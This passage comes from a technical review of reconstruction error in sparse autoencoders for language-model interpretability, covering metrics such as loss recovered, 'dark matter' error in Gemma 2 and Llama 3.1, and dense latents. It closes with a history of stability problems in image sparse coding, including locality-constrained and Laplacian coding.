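They reproduced Gurnee's gap with evenly spread random errors. With the new errors, the KL divergence was generally closer to that of the reconstruction, but how close varied considerably from layer to layer. At layer 6, which they studied in most detail, the two divergences were nearly equal for autoencoders with a range of L0 values. They write in the abstract that the errors are "no longer pathologically high", but in discussing the results they leave the dependence on the layer an open question. They also caution that they mostly compared averages, and that the pattern was less clear in individual cases.

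Later papers dropped the qualification. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) write in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that the effect "disappears" with the new baseline. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) say in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* that the errors are not pathologically large by more realistic standards. That is fair for layer 6, but for GPT-2 as a whole the evidence shows only that the effect is smaller, and in some layers much smaller.

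A Gaussian with the right covariance can still be unrealistic because it spreads the variance from massive activations over all its samples, whereas in the model that variance comes from a few positions. The version built from real activations avoids this problem and gave nearly the same results at layer 6.

That agreement weakens the more favorable explanation. Giglemiani and colleagues moved layer 1 activations step by step and recorded where the model's final activations changed fastest. This happened after 41 steps on average when they moved toward a real activation, and after 52 when they moved toward a Gaussian sample. Both moves also subtract the original activation, so the gap need not mean that the model is especially sensitive to real feature directions. When Lee and Heimersheim removed that component at layer 6, the difference between real and Gaussian directions almost vanished.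 Heimersheim and Mendel added a note to their report in September 2024 saying they were less confident in its results on sensitive directions.

Even where the new baseline matches the reconstruction, the error does about as much damage as a perturbation of the same length along the difference between two real activations. An autoencoder that left out real features would produce that kind of error. So the unfair baseline explains why Gurnee's ratio was so high, but the autoencoder may still be missing features.

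Lee and Heimersheim also tried end-to-end autoencoders, which are trained to preserve the model's output distribution. These autoencoders have large reconstruction errors but a low KL divergence. When the researchers moved activations along the error direction, the KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply, while the average distance between two activations at that layer is 82. Training an autoencoder this way can evidently produce large errors that have little effect on the output.

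### Why "loss recovered" looks so good

Papers often report the result of a substitution test as a percentage. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives the standard formula:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{SAE}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}}.$$

Here $\text{CE}_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss after replacing the activation with a vector of zeros. The score is 100% for a perfect reconstruction and 0% for one that is always zero.

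The score can be misleadingly high because its denominator is so large. Setting the whole residual stream to zero midway through a model erases everything the model has computed about the text, which greatly increases the loss. Suppose the original loss is 3.0, the loss with the reconstruction is 3.5, and the loss with zeros is 13.0. The autoencoder then scores 95%, although a 0.5 increase in loss means the model predicts text much less well. Reporting only the score also leaves out the two losses a reader would need to calculate that increase.

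Chaudhry and colleagues use a stricter comparison, replacing the activation with the batch's average activation. That average already contains what all activations have in common, so the loss rises less than it does with zeros. If it rose to 8.0 in the example, the same autoencoder would score 90%. Gupte and colleagues describe a KL version of the score, but its denominator is the KL divergence when zeros replace the activation, so it has the same weakness.

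High scores are also easy to reach, so they don't distinguish autoencoders well. For one setting on the language model Qwen3-8B, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that loss recovered rose only from 0.948 after training on 5 million tokens to 0.958 after 500 million. The autoencoders still improved over that range, with a score for automatically written explanations of the latents rising from 0.687 to 0.763 and the average number of active latents falling from 340 to 279. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), dictionaries whose vectors could move only slightly from their random starting points did about as well on substitution as fully trained ones. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for autoencoders, also uses loss recovered, but treats a good trade-off between sparsity and fidelity as necessary and not sufficient.

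Gao and colleagues proposed a different measure, the amount of compute needed to train a language model to the same loss. They inserted an autoencoder with 16 million latents into GPT-4, five sixths of the way through the network. The resulting loss corresponded to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. In a footnote, they report 98.2% loss recovered for the same autoencoder.

Both figures can be right because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. For illustration, if loss were proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, a model with a loss of 2.0 would have a loss of $2.0 \times 10^{0.05} = 2.24$ with a tenth of the compute. If substituting zeros gave a loss of 12, an autoencoder that raised the loss to 2.24 would have recovered 97.6% of the gap between 12 and 2.0.

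The 10% figure is a loss converted into compute, so it does not mean that the autoencoder missed 90% of what GPT-4 knows. It gives a much better sense of how much performance is lost than the 98.2% figure does, but the conversion requires a good scaling curve. Outsiders rarely have one, so most published autoencoders have no comparable number. The figure also describes only one autoencoder at one layer. Explaining a whole computation in terms of latents requires several autoencoders, and their errors accumulate unless each is added back as an unlabelled "error node".

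### Equal error, different damage

Squared error is still a decent guide to downstream loss within one family of autoencoders. When Gao and colleagues held the number of active latents fixed and varied only the dictionary size, both KL divergence and added loss followed a clean power law in the squared error. The relation no longer held when they changed the number of active latents after training. TopK autoencoders also had a lower loss than other designs with the same squared error.

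Across autoencoders, reconstruction error can be very weakly related to behaviour. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six autoencoders at the same place in Gemma-3 1B and tests how well the effects of individual latents account for their combined effect on three behaviours. Worse reconstruction did not go with more errors in the sign of the combined effect; the correlation between these errors and the fraction of variance unexplained ranged from −0.11 to −0.01.

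One cause is that nearly all the variance in the activations lies along one dominant direction. The autoencoders that Delisle and Tan trained on GPT-2 explain 99.6% of the total variance but leave about 14% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the figures are 99.96% and 33%. To remedy this, Delisle and Tan subtract the component along the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and add it back to the reconstruction. With the same number of active latents, plus one number for the separate component, substituting the reconstruction then degraded the language model by up to 44% less.

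*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves that squared error and sparsity together do not determine which information survives. For example, suppose the inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Reconstruction A turns the first into (1.5, 0) and copies the second exactly, while B copies the first and turns the second into (0, 1.5). Both have a total squared error of 0.25 and one active entry per input. Suppose a linear readout is then fitted to each set of vectors by ridge regression, with a penalty of 1 on the squared weights and targets of 1 for the first input and 0 for the second. The prediction for the first input is 0.50 from the original vectors, 0.69 from A and 0.50 from B. If the targets are swapped, the prediction for the second input is 0.50 from both the original vectors and A, but 0.69 from B.

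Deshpande's autoencoders are trained with an extra term that penalises such changes, averaged over many possible targets, with the readout refitted to the reconstructions each time. On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, three pairs of autoencoders that differed only in this term had squared errors within 0.31% of each other, but the term reduced the distortion of readouts by 10.6% to 11.4%. Across a large set of random targets, the new autoencoders did clearly better on 67% to 69% and the ordinary ones on 9% to 10%.

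GPT-2's later layers are not retrained on the reconstructions, so the substitution test is a separate question. On ordinary web text, the KL divergence with the new autoencoders was 0.97 to 0.99 times that with the ordinary ones, a small improvement. In a task called indirect object identification, the model reads a sentence in which, say, Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone, and it should predict "Mary". Accuracy on this task was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower with the new autoencoders. Average KL over web text can therefore improve while a particular ability gets worse, which is a problem for anyone who uses that average to decide whether an autoencoder is good enough to study the ability.

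*ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) replaced the activations at several layers with reconstructions at the same time. Much of the residual stream at one layer is a linear function of the stream a few layers earlier, so separate autoencoders encode the same information repeatedly. The method predicts the later activation from the earlier one with a linear map plus a constant, trains the later autoencoder only on the prediction error, and adds the prediction back when reconstructing. On four layers of Pythia-1.4B, these residual autoencoders explained 78% to 86% of the variance, depending on the number of active latents, compared with 82% to 90% for ordinary autoencoders.

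Residual autoencoders nevertheless preserved the model's predictions better in most settings. In the more realistic test, each autoencoder receives activations already altered by the earlier substitutions. On Gemma-2-9B, with 160 active latents per layer, the loss then rose by 0.74 to 1.09 with residual autoencoders and by 1.59 to 2.37 with ordinary ones. On Pythia, the residual ones did better with 160 or 320 active latents but worse at the lowest setting. Even the smaller increases on Gemma are large, and they show how quickly the damage grows when substituting more than one layer.

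Poduval and colleagues conclude that their autoencoders use their capacity for directions that matter for later computation. The result could also have a more mundane explanation. The method subtracts the predictable effects of earlier substitutions from each autoencoder's input, which keeps that input closer to the training data. That alone would help when one substitution follows another.

A second test avoids this problem by computing every reconstruction from the unmodified model's activations. The residual autoencoders did better in this test too, with a loss of 2.40 on Pythia at 320 active latents, against 2.26 for the original model. But each substitution overwrites the entire residual stream, so only the last one affects the output here. The residual method builds that last reconstruction from the codes of all four layers, while an ordinary autoencoder uses only its own code. The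 comparison shows that explained variance and preserved predictions can move in opposite directions, but it doesn't control for the number of active latents behind each reconstruction.

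## What the unexplained part contains in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1

A substitution test measures how much damage a reconstruction error does, but it doesn't show what the autoencoder left out. Gao and colleagues found a reason to doubt that larger dictionaries would eventually capture everything that is missing. A power law plus a constant best fitted the squared error of their autoencoders as the number of latents grew, which suggested that the error would level off above zero. They speculated that activations contain some denser structure, such as Gaussian noise, that a sparse code can't capture. Engels and colleagues called the unexplained variance "dark matter" and studied the error itself to find out what it contains.

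### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues used 329 public autoencoders for three language models: the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The Gemma autoencoders use JumpReLU, and the Llama ones use TopK with $k = 50$. The activations came from 300 passages of 1,024 tokens each. The researchers dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage, because autoencoders reconstruct early tokens more easily, which left about 247,000 activations. They fitted their regressions on 150,000 of these and scored them on the other 97,000.

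One regression predicts the squared length of the error $e$ from the activation $x$ with a single list of weights $a$. The other predicts the whole error vector with a matrix $B$:

$$\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}\big(a \cdot x - \lVert e \rVert^2\big)^2, \qquad \min_{B}\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert Bx - e \rVert^2.$$

The formulas omit the constant term that both regressions include. The score is $R^2$, the fraction of variance that the prediction explains.

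For the squared length, $R^2$ was between 70% and 95%. Engels and colleagues give this range for all their autoencoders, although their layer-by-layer results are low in the first few layers and drop steeply in the last few. Simpler predictors did clearly worse than the activation, including the token's identity, the number of active latents, the activation's length and the language model's loss. The token's identity did better than the activation only in the first few layers.

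A linear probe can predict the squared length of the error exactly if the activation is a sum of perpendicular features, each either absent or present with a fixed strength $s_i$, and the autoencoder misses some of them. The squared length is then the sum of $s_i^2$ over the missed features that are present, which a probe can compute by adding up the missed directions, each multiplied by its $s_i$. If the strengths vary, the prediction is only approximate. For strengths that follow a Poisson distribution with mean 1, the correlation is 0.90. Engels and colleagues give 0.73, but their formula works out to 0.90. They conclude that the error consists mostly of nearly perpendicular features that the autoencoder hasn't learned.

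They also found that a linear probe predicts the squared length of the activation itself almost perfectly, and called this reassuring for the linear representation hypothesis. But a linear probe can do the same for Gaussian noise around a large constant offset, which has no sparse features. If the noise is equally strong in every coordinate and the offset's squared length is 4.5 times the total variance, the probe explains 90% of the variation in squared length.

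For the error vector, $R^2$ ranged from 15% to 72%, falling as the dictionary grew and as L0 rose. Shrinkage alone does not seem to explain these values. The Gemma reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the originals, but if $B$ only restored the missing length, $Bx$ would point in nearly the same direction as $x$. The cosine similarity between them was only about 0.5.

Some linear predictability comes for free, however. An autoencoder that always returns zero has the error $e = x$, which a linear map predicts perfectly. For a less extreme case, suppose the reconstruction and the error are uncorrelated, both spread evenly over all directions, and the error makes up a share $p$ of the total variance. The best linear map then multiplies $x$ by $p$, and what remains is

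$$e - px = (1-p)\,e - p\,\hat{x}, \qquad \text{with a share } p(1-p) \text{ of the total variance.}$$

The map explains a share $p$ of the error, so an autoencoder that leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained would score 25% even if its error had no special structure. The low end of the measured range could arise this way. To score 72% this way, an autoencoder would have to miss 72% of the variance, so the high scores probably reflect directions that the autoencoder mostly fails to learn.

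### Three parts and a floor

The second regression splits the error into a linear error, $Bx$, and a nonlinear error, $e - Bx$. In the middle layers (layer 12 of the smaller Gemma model and layer 20 of the larger), when the dictionary grew and L0 stayed the same, the linear error shrank but the nonlinear error remained a roughly constant share of the total variance.

For layer 20 and an L0 of about 60, Engels and colleagues extended these trends to larger dictionaries. With $m$ latents, their split amounts to

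$$\text{FVU}(m) \approx \underbrace{\alpha m^{-\beta}}_{\text{features not yet learned}} + \underbrace{(c - \nu)}_{\text{lasting linear error}} + \underbrace{\nu}_{\text{nonlinear error}},$$

where FVU is the fraction of variance unexplained, $c$ is the floor of the power-law fit and $\nu$ is the constant share of nonlinear error. Suppose the total is 0.20, $c$ is 0.14 and $\nu$ is 0.10. Features not yet learned then account for 0.06, lasting linear error for 0.04 and nonlinear error for 0.10. In the actual fit $c$ also came out above $\nu$, so some linear error would remain at any dictionary size.

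If the trends hold, a larger dictionary can remove only the first term, but the evidence for them is limited. The floor is extrapolated beyond existing autoencoders. The nonlinear share stayed flat in two layers of Gemma, but in four other layers it fell somewhat as the dictionary grew, although there were too few autoencoders to be sure. The Llama collection has only two dictionary sizes per layer, too few to test the trend. The floor also applies to only one level of sparsity. Nonlinear error falls as L0 rises, so allowing more active latents can bring the error below that floor.

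*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats the cause of the constant as an open question and warns that the literature uses "dark matter" for several different quantities. One possible cause is features that lie on a curve, such as the circle of weekdays. But more dictionary vectors can approximate a curve more closely, so curvature alone doesn't prove that the error has a floor above zero.

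Engels and colleagues propose that the error has three sources:

$$e = \sum_{i > m} f_i d_i + \text{Dense}(x) + \text{Introduced}(x).$$

The sum covers the features that the autoencoder hasn't learned. The dense term is the part of the activation that doesn't fit into a small number of directions. The introduced term covers mistakes on features that the autoencoder has learned, such as a wrong weight or a slightly wrong direction. They hypothesize that unlearned features and the dense term make up most of the linear error, and that the introduced term makes up most of the nonlinear error.

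Testing whether the regression can tell these sources apart requires activations with a known composition. Reconstructions from a real autoencoder meet this requirement because they are sums of known dictionary vectors, so they were passed through the autoencoder again. Masking some latents simulated unlearned features, Gaussian noise on the input simulated the dense term, and noise on the output simulated the introduced term. The estimates of the two noise terms had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts added.

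The method failed on a different set of synthetic data, made from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions. Engels and colleagues hid some of the directions and added no noise, so there should have been no nonlinear error, but the method found some. The amount followed a parabola as they hid more directions. They suggest this happened because random directions lack the structure of a real dictionary. The calculation above also gives a parabola, since $p(1-p)$ is zero at both ends and largest in the middle. When features are too crowded for a linear map to separate, unlearned features alone can look like nonlinear error.

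But crowding can't easily explain the flat trend in Gemma's middle layers. When the error is small, $p(1-p)$ shrinks almost in proportion to $p$, so the nonlinear share should have fallen along with the total.

### How different the two kinds of error are

If the linear error contains unlearned features and the nonlinear error mostly doesn't, a new autoencoder should explain more of the linear error than of the nonlinear one. Engels and colleagues trained one new autoencoder on each error from a Gemma autoencoder with about 16,000 latents, for which the two errors were nearly equal in size. After about 100 million tokens, the new autoencoders left 54% of the variance unexplained for the linear error and 59% for the nonlinear error.

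They also had Llama 3.1 70B write an explanation for each of 1,000 latents from both new autoencoders and use it to predict which other texts activate the latent. These predictions were about five percentage points better for latents from the autoencoder trained on linear error. In a further test, the squared length of the nonlinear error was harder to predict from the activation than that of the linear error.

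All three differences go in the expected direction, but the gaps between the new autoencoders are small. The comparison also favours the linear error because $Bx$ is a linear function of $x$, so any feature of the activation can reappear in it as a direction. An interpretable latent trained on $Bx$ may therefore represent a feature that the original autoencoder had already learned.

The nonlinear error also hurts the model's performance. When Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the reconstruction in the running model, the loss recovered roughly in proportion to the size of the error added, with perhaps slightly more recovery for the linear error. An autoencoder that captured all of the linear error would therefore still leave much of the increase in loss.

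### Attempts to shrink the nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues first tried a better encoder. They kept the dictionary fixed and used gradient pursuit, a greedy search, to choose the active latents and their weights, using the same number of latents for each token as the original code. The search lowered the total fraction of variance unexplained by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. They suggest that it mostly repairs easy linear errors such as shrinkage.

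This weakens the case that the nonlinear error comes from a weak encoder. Greedy search isn't exact, so better encoding might still reduce the error, but the limit on active latents could also be a cause. In the two-vector example, the best possible one-entry codes for two inputs 0.017 apart had errors 0.58 apart. A linear map with ordinary-sized weights gives nearly the same output for two inputs that close, so almost all of that difference has to be nonlinear error. No encoder could have removed it without a second active entry. A limit on active latents would explain why the nonlinear error in Gemma falls as L0 rises.

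Nonlinear error may connect the two failures of sparse codes, reconstruction error and instability. Whenever a code swaps one strong latent for another and the reconstruction jumps, the nonlinear error jumps by almost the same amount. The experiments on Gemma don't show how much of the nonlinear error comes from these swaps.

The residual stream at layer 20 is the sum of the previous layer's stream and the outputs of an attention block and an MLP block. Engels and colleagues also tried to predict the layer 20 error from autoencoder reconstructions of these three components. Each reconstruction explained between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error and between 6% and 10% of the total error.

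The reconstruction at layer 20 explained 50% of the nonlinear error. But that number means little, because the nonlinear error is defined as $x - \hat{x} - Bx$, which includes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

Each extra autoencoder adds about 60 active latents, which is a lot for explaining a tenth of the error in a single activation. Researchers who trace a computation through several layers already have those codes, so they need little extra to get the same improvement.

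### Why "noise" is the wrong word

A trained autoencoder computes the same reconstruction error every time it is given the same activation, so the error isn't noise in the usual sense of something random that averages out over many examples. In that sense, even the nonlinear error is fully predictable from the input, though not by a linear map. Engels and colleagues report in their abstract that about half of the error vector and over 90% of its length are linearly predictable.

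A larger autoencoder also tends to have high error on the same tokens as a small one. For layer 20 of the larger Gemma model, multiplying each token's squared error under a small autoencoder by a single constant gave a good prediction of its squared error under a larger one, though the predictions got worse as the difference in size grew. In a sample of 100 tokens, the linear error shrank as the dictionary grew, while the nonlinear error on each token stayed about the same.

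This error is worse than noise for someone reading the labels of active latents, because the code omits similar content each time. Looking at more examples of the same kind won't reveal what is missing. Anyone who has the activation can still measure the size of the error for that token.

What an autoencoder omits also depends on its training text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) repeats the split for Gemma 2 9B with autoencoders trained on clinical text. Their error was smaller, less linearly predictable and more purely nonlinear than that of the general-purpose Gemma autoencoders. The paper attributes this to learnable clinical features that the general autoencoders had left in their linear error. This explanation is plausible, and the smaller error supports it. The drop in linear predictability is weaker evidence, since a smaller error can lower $R^2$ by itself, as in the calculation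 with $p$.

### Latents that are active much of the time

Researchers had noticed that some latents are dense, activating on 10% to 50% of tokens, and disagreed about whether these were a by-product of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They removed the directions of all latents active on more than 10% of tokens from the activations, then trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared again. Something in the activations themselves must therefore produce dense latents.

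Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite dictionary vectors. Weights in these codes can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two latents to describe a quantity that can be positive or negative. Several of these quantities are useful to the language model. Some dense latents track how far the token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text. In the last layers, others raise the probability of next tokens that begin with a particular letter, or help control how spread out the model's predictions are.

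A group of latents in the middle layers is harder to give fixed labels. One pair seemed to separate casino facts from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations toward one latent or the other in pairs like this and asked a language model which concept the continuation matched. When they gave the judge examples of the latents from the same text, it rated 2% to 5% of cases unclear, compared with 53% to 80% when the examples came from other texts. These latents may mark whatever topic is current, in which case no single label would fit them.

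Dense latents are different from the dense term in the error formula. A dense latent is part of the code and covers one direction, while the dense term is defined as what doesn't fit into a few directions. So the result shows that activations contain signals that aren't sparse, which makes the dense term more plausible, but it doesn't show what the remaining error contains. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

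### Larger errors on unfamiliar text

An autoencoder should do worse on activations unlike those it was trained on. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, checked this with a small GPT-2-style model trained from scratch on simple stories without spelling mistakes. The model reads one character at a time, and the typos didn't change word length, so misspelled text had no more tokens than clean text. They trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty. With a typo in every word, nearly 30% more distinct latents were active over a story than with no typos.

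They combined the reconstruction error and the active latents in one score:

$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1 - p_i}{p_i}.$$

Here $s$ is the median reconstruction error on the training data, $z_i$ is the weight of latent $i$, and $p_i$ is how often that latent was active in training. A rarely used latent therefore adds more to the score than a common one with the same weight. With typos in half the words, the mean score rose about 8%, from 527.9 to 568.7. Suresh and colleagues report that both the reconstruction error and the number of unusual latents increased, but the combined score doesn't show how much each contributed.

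They describe the extra latents as "spurious concepts" that the language model infers from typos. The experiment can't establish that, because the autoencoder had also never been trained on typos. Its code could become longer and less accurate even if the model handled the misspelled word well. In Llama 3.1 8B, typos also increased the number of active latents, and accuracy on a multiple-choice exam fell from 66.7% to 51.0% when 5% of the words contained a typo. But Llama normally splits a misspelled word into more tokens, which could account for some of the additional latents.

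TopK autoencoders can't activate more latents on unfamiliar text, so the mismatch would have to show up as a larger error or as different latents. Suresh and colleagues left TopK out of their experiments for this reason.

### Residuals for text and image embeddings

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, provide error figures for a much wider range of dense vectors. They trained TopK autoencoders on 30 sets of embeddings of images and captions. For language models, they averaged the middle layer's activations over all tokens of a caption. These are some of their residuals for COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, with 16,384 latents:

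| Model and input | k = 32 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomic Embed v1.5, captions | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| BGE Base, captions | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| OpenAI CLIP L/14, captions | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 4B, captions | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| OpenAI CLIP L/14, images | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| BEiT Large, images | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

Bangachev and colleagues call these residuals small and take them as support for the assumption that embeddings are sparse sums. Whether they are small depends on whether the figures are lengths or squared lengths, which the paper doesn't specify. The training procedure uses "residual" for the vector $x - \hat{x}$, which suggests that the table gives its length, but the training loss is the squared error. Since all embeddings have length 1, BEiT's 0.41 at $k = 32$ means that 17% of the squared length is missing if the figures are lengths, and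 41% if they are squared lengths. For Nomic Embed, the two readings give 2.5% and 16%.

Neither reading gives the fraction of variance unexplained. For example, if the mean embedding had a squared length of 0.5, the variance would be half the total squared length, so the fraction unexplained would be twice as large.

Comparisons within the table depend less on the definition. For the same CLIP model, the residual is larger for images than for captions at every $k$. Enlarging the dictionary lowers the residual less than allowing more active latents does. For BGE Base at $k = 32$, increasing the dictionary from 8,192 to 16,384 latents lowered the residual by 5%, while raising $k$ from 32 to 128 with the larger dictionary lowered it by 28%. For BEiT Large, the reductions were 9% and 19%. Two dictionary sizes are too few to tell whether these errors also approach a floor.

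## Image descriptors, 2009 to 2012: similar patches, different codes

Researchers who classified photographs ran into instability in sparse codes well before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model. They used the codes as input to a classifier rather than as explanations. In 2010, two groups pointed out that very similar image patches could receive quite different codes, and each proposed a remedy.

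### From patches to a classifier

Yang, Yu and colleagues described the pipeline in *Linear Spatial Pyramid Matching Using Sparse Coding for Image Classification* (2009). They cut each grey-scale image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, one every 8 pixels, so neighbouring patches overlap by half. A 300-by-300 image gives about 1,300 patches. A standard formula turns each patch into a SIFT descriptor, a vector of 128 numbers that records the directions in which brightness changes.

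Each descriptor then gets a sparse code over 1,024 dictionary vectors, which are learned from 50,000 descriptors. Yang and colleagues used the L1 penalty and set it so that about 10 entries in each code were active. Max pooling then combines the codes of all patches in a region by keeping the largest absolute weight on each dictionary vector. There are 21 regions (the whole image, its quarters and its sixteenths), so each image becomes 21 × 1,024 = 21,504 numbers. A linear classifier predicts the image's category from these numbers.

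The older method was vector quantization, which assigns each descriptor to the nearest dictionary vector with a weight of 1. It averages the codes in each region into a histogram, and it needed a slower, nonlinear classifier to work well. Yang and colleagues compared the methods on three image collections:

| Collection (training images per category) | Quantization, linear classifier | Quantization, nonlinear classifier | Sparse codes, linear classifier |
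|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 (30) | 58.8% | 64.0% | 73.2% |
| Caltech-256 (30) | 15.5% | 29.5% | 34.0% |
| 15 Scenes (100) | 65.3% | 76.7% | 80.3% |

Part of the gain comes from max pooling, which keeps the largest absolute weight. When Yang and colleagues averaged the absolute weights instead, accuracy on Caltech-101 fell from 73.2% to 66.7%. So sparse coding accounts for about 8 of the 14 points separating the two linear methods on that dataset, and max pooling accounts for the rest.

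### How the two groups stated the problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues proposed the first remedy in *Locality-Constrained Linear Coding for Image Classification* (2010). Three of them explained the reasoning in a patent application, *Locality-Constrained Linear Coding Systems and Methods for Image Classification* (Wang, Yu and Lv, 2011). They write that a coding scheme should generate similar codes for similar descriptors. Vector quantization can fail at this because its reconstruction errors are large. Sparse coding has smaller errors, but it "might select quite different bases for similar patches to favor sparsity" because the dictionary has more vectors than the descriptor has coordinates.

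Gao, Tsang and colleagues (2010), in *Local Features Are Not Lonely*, also complained that sparse coding may assign similar descriptors to different dictionary vectors. In a later journal version, *Laplacian Sparse Coding, Hypergraph Laplacian Sparse Coding, and Applications*, Chia, Gao and Tsang called this problem instability and attributed it to the oversized dictionary and to coding each descriptor independently. By 2014, the requirement that similar descriptors get similar codes was standard enough that *Locality-Constrained Low-Rank Coding for Image Classification* used it to define a good coding algorithm.

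These diagnoses fit the inequality in the worked example. But the word "select" suggests that the code changes abruptly, while a unique L1 code changes continuously with the patch. Two nearly identical patches therefore get very different codes only if the active dictionary vectors overlap heavily. The patent application also doesn't measure how often similar patches get different codes.

### Penalising distant dictionary vectors

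Locality-constrained linear coding, or LLC, replaces the L1 penalty with one that depends on distance:

$$\min_{z}\; \lVert x - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j p_j^2 z_j^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j z_j = 1, \qquad p_j = \exp\!\big(\lVert x - d_j \rVert / h\big).$$

The factor $p_j$ grows with the distance between the descriptor and dictionary vector $d_j$, and $h$ sets how fast it grows. Weights on distant dictionary vectors are therefore penalized more heavily, and the codes of two similar descriptors will have most of their weight on the same nearby dictionary vectors. Because the weights sum to 1, adding the same vector to the descriptor and to every dictionary vector leaves the code unchanged.

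The penalty is quadratic, so the best weights come from solving one system of linear equations, and they change continuously with the descriptor. For the same reason, hardly any weights are exactly zero. Wang and colleagues set the small ones to zero afterwards.

They also proposed a faster version, which fits each descriptor using only its $K$ nearest dictionary vectors, with weights that still sum to 1. With 2,048 dictionary vectors, processing a 300-by-300 image took 0.24 seconds, including computing the descriptors and pooling the codes. Yang and colleagues had needed about one second for the encoding alone, though possibly on a slower computer.

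For the two inputs at 18 and 19 degrees in the worked example, vector quantization gives the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 1.41 apart. Fast LLC with $K = 2$ gives (0.512, 0.488) and (0.484, 0.516), which are 0.039 apart, the same distance as between the exact two-entry codes. The distance is smaller than with vector quantization because each code can use a second entry.

The shortcut brings back a smaller form of the problem that LLC was meant to solve, because the code can still jump when the list of nearest neighbours changes. With the third dictionary vector, $d_3 = (0, 1)$, added and the input at 45 degrees, the nearest dictionary vector is $d_2$, while $d_1$ and $d_3$ tie for second place. Just below 45 degrees the code is (−0.21, 1.21, 0), and just above it is (0, 0.85, 0.15). The distance between these codes is 0.44, however close the two inputs are.

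Liu, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Image Classification Based on Non-negative Locality-constrained Linear Coding*, found that LLC's accuracy is also sensitive to the choice of $K$. Their version, which forbids negative weights, was less sensitive and about 1% to 4% more accurate. Negative weights are a plausible cause, since the sum-to-one rule allows large weights of opposite sign to cancel, as in the code (−0.21, 1.21, 0).

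A more basic drawback of LLC for explaining a vector is that it may not separate the vector's features. Suppose a vector is the sum of two perpendicular features of equal strength. A sparse code can represent both separately, but LLC favours a dictionary vector close to the sum, if there is one, and would describe the input as similar to a known combination. That is fine for recognising a patch of fur, but sparse codes are attractive for studying language models because they decompose vectors into features.

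The effect on accuracy was mixed. *A feature fusion based localized multiple kernel learning system* lists 73.44% for LLC against 73.20% for sparse coding in one comparison, and 41.19% against 34.02% in another. The sparse-coding figures match Yang and colleagues' results on Caltech-101 and Caltech-256 with 30 training images per category. The first difference is smaller than the 0.54-point standard deviation across Yang and colleagues' runs. The second is large, but it could come from a larger dictionary rather than better stability. LLC's speed makes larger dictionaries practical, and doubling the dictionary from 512 to 1,024 vectors had raised Yang and colleagues' accuracy on Caltech-101 by 2 points.

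### Tying similar patches together

Laplacian sparse coding, the method of Gao, Tsang and colleagues, keeps the L1 penalty and adds a term that links descriptors to each other. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Laplacian affine sparse coding with tilt and orientation consistency for image classification*, extended it to tilted and rotated copies of an image. Without those copies, their objective reduces to the original one:

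$$\min_{D,\,z_1,\dots,z_N}\; \sum_i \Big( \lVert x_i - D z_i \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z_i \rVert_1 \Big) + \frac{\beta}{2} \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\, \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert_2^2 .$$

The number $W_{ij}$ is the similarity of descriptors $i$ and $j$. Both methods measure it by histogram intersection, which sums the smaller of the two descriptors' values over all coordinates. To save computation, they keep only the similarities between each descriptor and its five nearest neighbours and set the rest to zero. These similarities define a graph whose edges join similar patches, and the last term penalizes any difference between the codes at the two ends of an edge. The name comes from the graph's Laplacian matrix, which gives a compact way to write that term.

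In the worked example with $\lambda = 0.2$, the L1 codes of the two inputs were 0.039 apart. Joining the inputs by an edge with $\beta W_{12} = 0.1$ halves that distance to 0.020. The average of the two codes stays the same, so each code moves toward the other, and each reconstruction becomes slightly less accurate. With a very large $\beta$, both inputs would get the same code, even if the difference between them mattered.

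Each code also now depends on the patch's neighbours in the graph, as well as on its vector and the dictionary, so the same patch can get a different code if its neighbours are different. This can be acceptable for classification, but if someone reads the code as an explanation of one vector, part of that explanation comes from other vectors.

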